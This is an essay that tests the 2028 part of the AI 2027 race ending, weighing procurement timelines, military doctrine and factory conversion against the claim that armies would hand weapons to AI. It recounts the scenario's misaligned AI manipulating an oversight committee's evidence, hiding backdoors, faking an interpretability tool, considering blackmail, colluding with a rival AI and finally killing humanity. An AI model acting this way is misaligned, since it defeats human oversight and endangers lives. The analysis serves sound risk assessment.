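# Could militaries and industry hand weapons and robot factories to AI within a year? Testing the AI 2027 race ending

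## What AI 2027 says happens in 2028

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to October 2027, when the company's newest AI is already more capable than the best humans in most fields. The story then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain returns to a safer design and a small human committee stays in charge. In the "race" ending, the United States keeps developing a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't intend) to beat China. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and in 2030 AI kills humanity.

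The year 2028 falls between the arrival of superintelligence and the killing, and much depends on how fast people and factories can move. Generals have to hand military functions to an AI, governments have to waive rules, and existing plants have to switch to making robots, reaching a million a month by December. Armies and industries have long attempted similar changes, at various speeds, so we can ask whether the year is possible even if we fully accept the superintelligence.

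### From the vote to the robots

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's safety researchers have evidence in October 2027 that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The scenario's two endings split at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain begins running 400,000 copies of Agent-5 internally in November, and the committee finds nothing alarming because Agent-5 manipulates the evidence the committee sees.

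In December 2027 the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day, and within a few months most senior officials treat it as a trusted adviser whose loss would feel disabling. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup by then, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that humans keep a lead in physical capabilities and hold the nuclear weapons, while an AI with the whole future ahead of it loses almost nothing by waiting. Even so, the narrator says this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, so the political defeat comes before the factories.

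By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. OpenBrain has released it to the public, and the authorities who must approve its high-level decisions almost always do. It convinces the American military that China is using its own AI, from a fictional company named DeepCent, to build new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist whatever China can produce "within a few months". (The phrase most naturally refers to when the American weapons will be ready, though it could also refer to what China can produce in that time.) Senior commanders put aside their discomfort at letting machines act without human approval, and they speed up Agent-5's deployment into the armed forces and the defense industry.

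Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Neither government knows that the American and Chinese AIs have agreed to support each other's interests against the humans. Each government's buildup then gives the other a real reason to be afraid.

Both countries then open networks of special economic zones, where AI acts as central planner and the government waives red tape. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct every detail of their work building the factories. Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and weapons, but most goes to building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

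The AI Futures Project takes the Second World War as its model, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Existing factories convert to making robots, which help build better factories, which make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own sources of energy and raw materials. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the conversion at about five times the wartime speed but say they are very uncertain. Without trade, the zone economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it faster. One of the reference points for this doubling time is a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai plant, which makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons itself. This is a fair indication of how much material a modern factory can process, but weaker evidence that a factory could reproduce itself,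 since a car plant does not make its own presses, chips and machine tools.

The million-a-month figure is less definite than it looks. The sentence that contains it follows a passage about both America and China, so "they" could mean the two countries together, which would roughly halve what each has to achieve. AI 2027 doesn't give a month for the military's decision, but the decision comes after the words "It is now mid-2028", so the zones have about six months at most to reach their output. AI 2027 also describes the robots only as "a variety", and a million small warehouse carts would be a very different achievement from a million humanoids.

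In 2029 the two countries, both heavily armed with new weapons, agree to stop the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The treaty is a sham, and the real bargain is between the two misaligned AIs. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded and new ones open around the world. People know by then that the machines would overpower them in a fight, but they grow more trusting with each week that passes without harm. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

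### Four degrees of military handover

"Handing the military to AI" can mean at least four things. An AI can advise commanders who still make the decisions. It can design weapons, which people then choose whether to buy and use. It can control weapons production, deciding what factories make and how much. Or it can command weapons, selecting targets and ordering attacks without a person approving each one. A government could easily hand over some of these roles without the others. For example, a defense ministry could let an AI design every missile in its arsenal and still require a human decision before each launch.

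AI 2027 is clear about AI's role in giving advice, which is the sole subject of its December 2027 section, and about its role in design. Agent-5's designs are generations ahead of human ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland list some of the weapons they have in mind, including small attack drones that need no signal from an operator and undersea drones that tail enemy nuclear submarines, ready to strike them all at once. The scenario also specifies who plans production and who instructs the workers, but not who owns the factories, who signs the contracts or whether any official can still cancel an order.

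AI 2027 is vague about whether the AIs get command of the weapons. The main evidence that they do is a remark about taking humans out of the loop, which could mean the approval of individual strikes or the slower reviews by which armed forces accept new equipment. The same list of weapons ideas includes a version of Agent-5 for command and control, because in every wargame it proves to be by far the best strategist the United States has. That is a good reason to listen to its advice, but it doesn't amount to authority to open fire, and the story never makes clear who can launch nuclear weapons at the end of 2028. In its short summary of the plot, the AI Futures Project describes the government deploying AI throughout the military to improve "decision making and efficiency", which sounds more like advice than command. Yet by 2030 drones are hunting survivors at an AI's direction, so command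 has passed to the machines by then, although no scene shows anyone granting it.

Commanders may not need to give AI command of the weapons. An AI that designs the weapons and runs the factories could build in a hidden way to take control of them later. Agent-5 already does something similar in AI 2027, putting subtle backdoors into the copies of itself that handle classified information. If that is the intended route, commanders could keep command, but they would have to hand over design and production, and inspectors would have to miss the backdoors.

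### The claims that have to hold

In AI 2027, the steps from Agent-5's warning to an AI that can act alone depend on five claims, any one of which could be false even if the other four are true.

1. Commanders consent. The AI Futures Project does not rely on irresistible persuasion for this. In its view the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want what it offers and are afraid of China.
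2. Governments waive the rules, both those for buying weapons and those for building on a site. In the scenario's own late 2026, the Defense Department's use of OpenBrain's AI is slow "due to the bureaucracy and DOD procurement process". Less than two years later that obstacle has more or less gone.
3. Factories convert, so that plants built for cars or other goods make robots within months.
4. Parts suffice. A robot needs motors, sensors, batteries and precision gears, and somebody has to make those in matching numbers. The notes to the race ending deal with raw materials, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect new mines and new chemical processes to supply, and have much less on components.
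5. Machines come to need no people, and can mine, generate power, make chips and repair themselves.

The killing in 2030 depends on that last claim. An AI runs on chips in data centers that draw electricity from a grid, and in 2028 people still maintain nearly all of this. They also mine the ore and build the new factories. If Agent-5 killed them that year, it would start to lose its own hardware as soon as something broke that robots couldn't fix or replace. AI 2027 accounts for this by having the AI release its bioweapon only "once a sufficient number of robots have been built". By the time Consensus-1 acts, only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy, in part by collecting old equipment for scrap.

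Until the machines reach that point, a misaligned AI has a selfish reason to keep people alive and working, and people who noticed the misalignment would have some leverage. It might not be much, because an AI with enough weapons could try to coerce the workers it still needed. But people would still have time to notice and respond, and how much time depends largely on the speed of the buildout. In the scenario they have about two and a half years, from December 2027 to mid-2030, and the first year of robot production is a major reason the period is that short.

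### The authors' hedges and their revised dates

AI 2027 includes many caveats about its scenario. It compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war, and the later parts to guessing the chess moves of a much stronger player. The team explored many other branches while writing and says it isn't particularly attached to the one it published. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team chose what seemed most likely on large questions such as timelines, misalignment and government involvement, then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. The AI's exact goals, for example, got a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

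The figure of a million robots a month by December 2028 looks like a detail of this kind. If the true figure were 300,000, the forecast would still hold up well enough. It would be far more damaging if the whole sequence took ten years, because people would then have most of a decade to change course.

The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier since publication. In April 2025 the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that matches humans generally, though their medians were somewhat later, and Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". That December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the April model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running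 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the climb from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The largest change came on November 10, 2026, with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself causes most of the speed-up. That would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the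 scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under half. Ramez Naam disagrees more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply, with the gap widening.

If Naam is right and superintelligence comes in 2032, the question about 2028 applies to 2033 instead. In AI 2027, institutions and factories take roughly thirteen months to get from OpenBrain's first use of Agent-5 to producing a million robots a month, and one can ask whether that is long enough whatever the starting year. A later start would change some of the conditions. The world might by then have many more robot factories and armies more used to AI, or it might have laws written to prevent such a handover. An arrival in 2027 would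 leave little time for any of that, and Agent-5 would have to begin with roughly the factories, suppliers and procurement offices that exist today.

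## Whether commanders would give AI control of weapons

The rest of the 2028 story depends on the commanders' consent, and in AI 2027 they have recent reasons to refuse. After the leak about Agent-4 in October 2027, Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. About eight months later, the military rushes Agent-4's successor into service.

### How Agent-5 wins consent

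Agent-5 advises senior officials on how to get what they already want, but it tilts its advice toward its own interests. It also brokers favors, telling one official what a senator cares about and proposing a deal. It mostly follows the rules, though it might blackmail an especially stubborn official if it were sure nobody would find out. Some officials refuse to use it. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that these officials lose out to rivals who use it, so by mid-2028 the people still making decisions are probably the ones who trust it most.

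The generals agree after the AI reports new Chinese weapons and offers better ones. The AI also has a record in wargames, but the wargames appear only in a note, so it's unclear how much they influence the decision.

All of this is ordinary lobbying, done extremely well. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superintelligence might be able to talk anyone into anything, but they leave that power out of the story. Many important people in it already believe that Agent-5 is trustworthy, and they also have voters, the opposition party and unemployment to worry about. The short version of AI 2027 describes wide deployment as "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

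This makes the story easier to believe and to test, because it can be compared with past lobbying. In the late 1950s, American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The warnings helped speed up American missile programs before satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles. Frightening reports about a rival can therefore lead a government to buy weapons, but it's harder to think of a contractor that also asked to command the weapons it sold.

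### What each step can achieve

Trust alone is enough for officials to take AI's advice, the first degree of handover. It is nearly enough for them to let AI design weapons, because they can still test a design before they buy it. The report about China adds a reason to hurry, which matters most for production, where the government has to spend money and waive rules. To hand over command, officials would need to believe that waiting for a human decision before each attack could lose the war. Some of the weapons in Agent-5's report give them a reason to believe this, since a hypersonic missile leaves the defender only minutes to respond.

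Officials would have trouble checking that report. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed a similar problem in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents on how much information they sent in, so they sent in bogus reports. Scharre thinks a modern AI that estimates a 70 percent chance of attack would also be hard to check, because nobody has a baseline to test it against and its explanation may not match its actual reasoning. He adds that a government can count its rival's ships and aircraft but has no good way to compare algorithms. American satellites might find a new Chinese missile plant, but they couldn't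 show how good DeepCent's targeting software was.

In AI 2027, a small group of officials plans for a possible rogue AI in August 2027, and the intelligence agencies worry most that it would ally with a foreign adversary. Agent-5 makes its deal with the Chinese AI a few months later. An official who remembered the plan would want someone to confirm the claims about China without relying on Agent-5. That might be difficult by mid-2028, since most senior officials take Agent-5's advice and its copies know everything important that happens in the government.

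Winning a wargame shows that Agent-5 is good at strategy, but it is weak evidence of loyalty, because an AI that planned to betray its commanders later would play just as well. To test its loyalty, researchers would have to look inside the system. In the story, Agent-5 has already prepared for this with a fake interpretability tool, which gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless.

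The real Pentagon has recently put more weight on exercises, which would help an AI that wins them. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Pentagon's Project Agincourt to speed up its use of autonomous weapons, wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems expand. They also said that being ready on paper won't be enough, and that commanders must be able to use a system in combat. Without a war, Agent-5 could offer only exercise results as evidence. Scharre thinks militaries are often conservative about new ways of fighting partly because they can't know what works until they fight.

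### Evidence that the handover could be fast

AI already advises American commanders on a large scale. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. The clearest result so far comes from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military find and process targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026), gives an intelligence official's figures for its speed. Before Maven used computer vision, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model, Claude, raised it to 5,000.

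These figures measure the staff's speed but not their accuracy. They also far exceed the actual rate of strikes. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. At Maven's top speed, staff could have processed all of those in under three days. Processing speed was evidently no longer the limit on strikes, and perhaps aircraft, munitions or the approval of strikes was. Steckler adds that the faster bombing brought no strategic success.

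Even so, Maven shows how a human decision can become a formality without anyone giving up authority. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that time pressure and people's tendency to trust machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defense. An officer who spent five seconds on each of 5,000 targets would finish in about seven hours and satisfy the proposed rule, but it's hard to believe that the officer would have made 5,000 real decisions.

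American doctrine is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of the unpublished text. In the earlier approach a human started each action, while the new text describes AI starting actions as humans monitor. It says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be true today, but it could change if AI starts actions in the way the new guidance describes.

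The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. It fell out with Anthropic over the company's objections to the use of its AI in domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic sued the administration in March 2026, but in June NDTV still described it as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks. By August, according to Steckler, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails Anthropic wanted, and both had faced criticism and resignations. So one supplier's refusal doesn't stop the military for long if other companies will supply the technology. If an AI appeared almost perfectly reliable, as Agent-5 does, Amodei's objection about reliability would no longer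 be persuasive, though his argument that humans should make the final decision would still apply.

Creating a new command is slower. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to expand the use of autonomous weapons across the armed forces. It is due to start on October 1, 2027, a year and a day later. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command alone, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and its budget powers may need a new law. In December the Pentagon set more milestones, including choosing a nominee by early January. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the annual defense bill looks weak.

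People in this command would oversee the use of machines, and the Pentagon has allowed a year to set it up, even with an impatient defense secretary behind it. AI 2027 gives its military only a few months for a much larger change. If the command existed by 2028, it would still make Agent-5's job easier, because it would have officers whose careers depended on autonomous weapons. The Army already wants to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028.

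### Why commanders might hold back

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, from technical problems to politics. Some concern buying and making equipment, while culture, testing, integration and oversight have more to do with whether anyone will use it. Steckler writes about present AI, so we have to ask whether a superintelligence would remove each obstacle.

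Steckler's main example of military culture is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Army treated the drones as helpers for helicopter pilots and kept the program until 2025, long after the pairing was clearly working badly. Some units had started going to war without their Shadows. Senior leaders can order troops to take a new weapon, but the troops may ignore it. Agent-5 could design a drone that pilots wanted, unlike the Shadow. But hundreds of thousands of junior officers and sergeants would have to change their habits, and Agent-5 would probably find them harder to win over than the generals it talks to every day.

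Testing can take years even after a quick start. The Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the Fire Scout, in 2012 and flew it in 2013, but didn't clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It can do this because its drones are cheap and soldiers stop using any model that fails. A government could use the same approach for small attack drones, but it would be much worse for an AI that commands many weapons at once, because if the AI failed, people might be unable to stop using it.

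The Pentagon is also cutting the number of people who check its weapons. In May 2025 it ordered its testing office to cut nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts. If Agent-5 hid backdoors in weapons it designed, inspectors like these would have to find them.

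Integration means fitting a weapon into the way units train, communicate and supply themselves. In 2024, during fighting against the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. Large numbers of drones would also have to share airspace and radio frequencies with aircraft and artillery. A superintelligence could be very good at this coordination. It could also avoid much of the problem by forming new units that use only its own weapons, so that existing units barely have to change. This seems to me the best answer to Steckler's point about integration, though even the new units would need bases, spare parts and people who know how to handle the weapons.

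Oversight is the main obstacle to the AI 2027 scenario. Army drone flights normally need an approved schedule, a risk assessment and a briefing, and an armed aircraft may need clearance to fire. Pilots recalled waiting five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Commanders set these limits, so they could relax them. But Steckler finds it hard to foresee military leaders losing their authority to approve force in the near future, unless there is a war much larger and faster than any so far.

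Ukraine's drones still depend on human pilots. Every unmanned system needs at least one, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but a person usually picks the target, and the software completes the approach if jamming cuts the link. Pilots appear to be needed for technical reasons. Small drones can't carry much computing power, and the best object-detection software performs roughly 30 percent worse on such devices than in the laboratory. Ukraine has strong reasons to want a drone that jamming can't stop, and it would probably buy one that outperformed its pilots. Its experience therefore shows the limits of current drones but is little evidence of whether a desperate army would refuse machines that worked.

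Scharre expects humans to lose real-time control of fighting eventually, but over several decades. He says American officers strongly believe that humans should stay "in the loop", although official policy doesn't require it, and he compares their resistance with the cavalry's lack of enthusiasm for tanks. An enemy that makes worse decisions but makes them faster could change their minds. He imagines commanders becoming like coaches on the sidelines, able to adjust the plan but too slow to intervene in each move. His estimate of decades doesn't assume that superintelligence arrives in 2027, so it isn't directly comparable with AI 2027's six months. His reasons for caution still apply, because they come from how armies learn.

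Militaries have accepted machine control where people are too slow. Since at least the 1980s, some missile defenses have had automatic modes, including one on American warships that, once a person switches it on, can shoot down incoming missiles without human approval for each shot. The Army kept using Patriot batteries after they were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Agent-5's warning about hypersonic missiles and a nuclear first strike is an argument for expanding this exception. Agent-5 could first ask for control of interceptors, a modest request by 2028 standards, and then for authority to attack the launchers before they fire. Steckler accepts that full autonomy can save lives in missile defense and that the line between defense and attack is blurred.

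### The rules on autonomous and nuclear weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, doesn't ban them. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Some weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The waiver is meant for situations like the one in AI 2027, where Agent-5 warns about China.

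In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the policy within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a revised text. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a more basic problem, that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress was considering at least some safeguards in October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). The directive covers only the last degree of handover, so it wouldn't stop an AI from advising generals, designing missiles or planning the factories that make them.

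The policy on nuclear launch is stricter. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A later government could change these policies, but giving an AI launch authority would openly break with the stated positions of both the United States and China.

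Agent-5 would have the most influence in "informing" the president's decisions. A president could keep sole authority to launch while an AI supplied the warning of an attack, the estimate of its size and the list of options. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles and judged it false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. If Agent-5 ran the warning system and also advised the person reading it, there might be nobody able to question a warning as Petrov did. Agent-5 could also threaten the nuclear balance without launching anything, by using its undersea drones to follow the other side's missile submarines.

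International rules will probably come too late to affect a handover in 2028. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have until late 2028 to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. By then, the factories in AI 2027 are making nearly a million robots a month.

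### Would China's Communist Party delegate?

The Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands it. Political commissars serve alongside its commanders and share responsibility for major decisions, so that no officer can easily turn a unit against the Party. An AI that could direct weapons by itself seems like the kind of independent power this system exists to prevent. The Party might also worry about who trained the AI, who could alter its instructions, and whether a commissar could detect disloyalty in it.

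But the same fear could make AI command attractive. Xi has removed many senior officers, and in October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice chairmen. Official Chinese military writing has long included complaints that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. A leader who doubts his generals' loyalty and competence might prefer a system that carries out his orders directly. He would see this as taking control back from his officers, even though an American would call it delegating to a machine.

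Party control could speed up or stop a handover of weapons to AI, depending on whether the leader thinks he controls the AI. If he thinks he does, he can move faster than an American president because he doesn't need Senate confirmation and a supplier is unlikely to sue him. If not, he can stop the handover just as quickly. Either way, he would probably keep nuclear launch for himself, since giving it up would remove the strongest guarantee of his authority.

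AI 2027 doesn't explain how China's AIs overcome the General Secretary's fear of misaligned AI. In November 2027 Chinese safety researchers present evidence of misalignment that leaves him "genuinely scared", and he offers the United States large concessions in exchange for a pause. By mid-2028 China's own AIs are asking his military for the same powers as Agent-5, and the story then skips to China building its zones too. He might have decided that an American AI was the greater danger, since he expects it could help overthrow his government. But he already understands the main argument against the handover, so he would be a natural person to refuse it.

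American officials would consent only if they believed that China had delegated control to AI or soon would, whether or not that was true. A slow and suspicious Communist Party would therefore help to prevent the race only if Washington could see that China was moving slowly.

### Would fear work as well as war?

Steckler thinks a total war with an equal enemy would reduce most of the obstacles to military AI. Political resistance would be among the first to fade, and bureaucracy would speed up at the same time. Cultural resistance within the military would last for a while and then fade too. But militaries still couldn't get components that no available factory makes, and commanders would still refuse equipment that put their own forces at unacceptable risk.

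AI 2027 has no such war in 2028, but it has a feared rival and a superintelligence, which together might have some of the same effects. The last column below is my estimate of how close they would come to the effects of a war.

| Obstacle | Total war, according to Steckler | Superintelligence and a feared rival, without war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain | Better designs remove many of them |
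| Culture | Gives way once the consequences are real | Gives way at the top first, and more slowly among the troops |
| Testing | Speeds up, but keeps a minimum standard | Simulations are fast, while independent field tests still take time |
| Integration | Stays complex despite the urgency | Gets easier if AI weapons have their own units |
| Oversight | Some human approval remains in the near term | Weakens first in missile defense and last in nuclear launch |

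Armies have often been slow to change when they feared defeat but had not yet suffered it. Ukrainian leaders resisted the small piloted drones that their army now depends on, until soldiers at the front needed them to avoid losing more ground. The US Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine, even though they were already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Those wars didn't threaten the survival of the United States. A nuclear first strike would, so a credible warning of one should have a stronger effect, but in the scenario's 2028 nobody has yet lost a battle to China's new weapons.

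A closer precedent comes from the Cold War. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons by certain commanders if an attack left no time or means to reach him. The United States wasn't at war, but it feared losing its leaders or communications in the first minutes of one. Agent-5 relies on much the same fear. Final instructions went out in late 1959, more than two years after the approval. Eisenhower gave the authority only to officers he could question and dismiss, and only for a narrow set of emergencies.

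I expect a frightened government would treat Agent-5 similarly, at least at first. Within six months it could plausibly let the AI design most new weapons, run missile defenses in automatic mode and direct drones in areas where jamming cuts them off from their pilots. It seems much less likely to give the AI general authority to attack in that time without a war, and less likely still to let it launch nuclear weapons. The partial handover may be enough for Agent-5 if it can hide backdoors in the weapons it designs and officials can buy and build those weapons fast enough.

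## How long weapons procurement takes, and what can shorten it

In AI 2027, Agent-5 promises the American military new weapons within a few months. A major American weapon usually takes about eleven years. But that average comes mostly from ships, aircraft and missiles, which are much harder to make than a cheap drone, and it includes waiting time that a frightened government could skip. The average is therefore weak evidence against Agent-5's timeline until we know what takes up the eleven years.

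### From a stated need to the first shot

An American weapon starts as a requirement, a document in which an armed service describes something it can't yet do. The service then needs money, and it starts drawing up each budget roughly two years before it can spend the money. Companies compete for the contract, and a loser can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has up to 100 days to decide. The winner develops and tests the weapon. Ordinary troops then test it too, because the law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions. If the results are good enough, officials approve full production. The Pentagon says a weapon has reached "initial operational capability" when some units have it and can operate and maintain it.

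GAO's annual review of the most expensive weapons, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026), covers 104 programs that will cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. The 43 major programs that had reached initial capability took an average of 132 months from program start to get there. Another 17 that hadn't reached it were expected to take an average of 149 months. Both averages probably understate how long procurement takes, because they leave out the time before a program formally starts and the programs that have no delivery date or never deliver. The Army spent more than seven years on an armored vehicle, the M-10 Booker, before giving up on it. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

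The Precision Strike Missile is an example of fairly quick procurement. The Army wanted a longer-range successor to a missile it first fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and it made the job easier by choosing one that fits its existing launchers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Army pays Lockheed Martin and Raytheon to develop competing designs |
| December 2019 | Lockheed's missile makes its first flight |
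| 2020 | Raytheon drops out |
| September 2021 | Full development begins, and the Army orders a few missiles for early use |
| September 2023 | The first of these missiles start to reach troops |
| July 2025 | The program enters its production phase after 11 flight tests |
| 2026 | The Army fires the missile in the war with Iran |

The first missiles reached soldiers about six years after the competing contracts, and combat use came nearly nine years after them. By mid-2026 Lockheed had delivered almost 100 missiles, and the Army's plan for more than 800 runs through fiscal 2030. The program also shows that the Pentagon already knows how to field a weapon before it finishes testing it, since troops had their first missiles almost two years before the production phase began. But the Army planned to have only 54 of these early missiles by the end of 2025, and failures in the first round of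 operational tests then delayed the decision on full-rate production by six months.

### What fills the years

Politicians could shorten the wait for money and permission faster than any other delay. Since October 1, 2026, the government has been running on a stopgap budget, signed in September, that lasts until December 11. This law bars the Pentagon from starting production of anything Congress hadn't already funded for production, and from raising production rates beyond what last year's funds would support (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Stopgaps like this are common, and if Congress had no full budget ready by October 1, 2028, about five weeks before a presidential election, the same ban would apply to Agent-5's new weapons.

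Congress can write exceptions, though, and it can move fast when its members are afraid. Three days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, both houses approved $40 billion in emergency money. A president can order the Pentagon to drop its own reviews, but needs Congress for new money and changes to the law. Private investors could supply some of the money. They put nearly $50 billion into defense technology in 2025, according to Steckler, and in AI 2027 they put trillions into the zones. They could pay for a missile factory before the government ordered any missiles, if they felt sure the order would come.

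A superintelligent designer could shorten engineering more than any other part of procurement. The Navy expected its new radar-hunting missile to be ready in July 2024 and now expects it in September 2026, largely because flight tests kept exposing software faults. An AI that wrote nearly faultless software might have saved most of those two years. It could also redesign a weapon in hours when the need changed. That would help a lot, because GAO thinks one of the Pentagon's worst habits is to set detailed requirements years in advance and then build to them even if they are outdated.

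The Pentagon rates technologies on a nine-step scale, and GAO generally counts one as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Everything Agent-5 invented would start below that level, however good the design, because nobody would have built it yet. Officials might trust its calculations more than a human engineer's, perhaps with good reason, but relying on them would mean ordering thousands of units of a design that had never flown.

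A better designer would shorten testing, since simulations can catch many faults and a sound design fails less often. But each missile test would still use up a missile that somebody has to build. After the hypersonic missile that the Army and Navy share had problems in flight tests, the services put production on hold until a test succeeded. The contractor then struggled to keep the same people in the same jobs between production runs, which slowed its work. The Navy now lists a shortage of missiles to test as one of the main risks to putting the weapon on its ships. A design that worked the first time would have avoided much of this trouble. A White House order could have let production continue, at the risk of building many faulty missiles.

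Better designers and waivers do little to relieve a shortage of plants, suppliers and skilled workers. The Navy has spent nearly $1 billion since 2021 to improve the two shipyards that build its newest destroyers, yet the ships are up to 55 months late. The builders blame frequent design changes, which an AI might prevent, but also their suppliers and the difficulty of hiring enough workers at the wages they pay.

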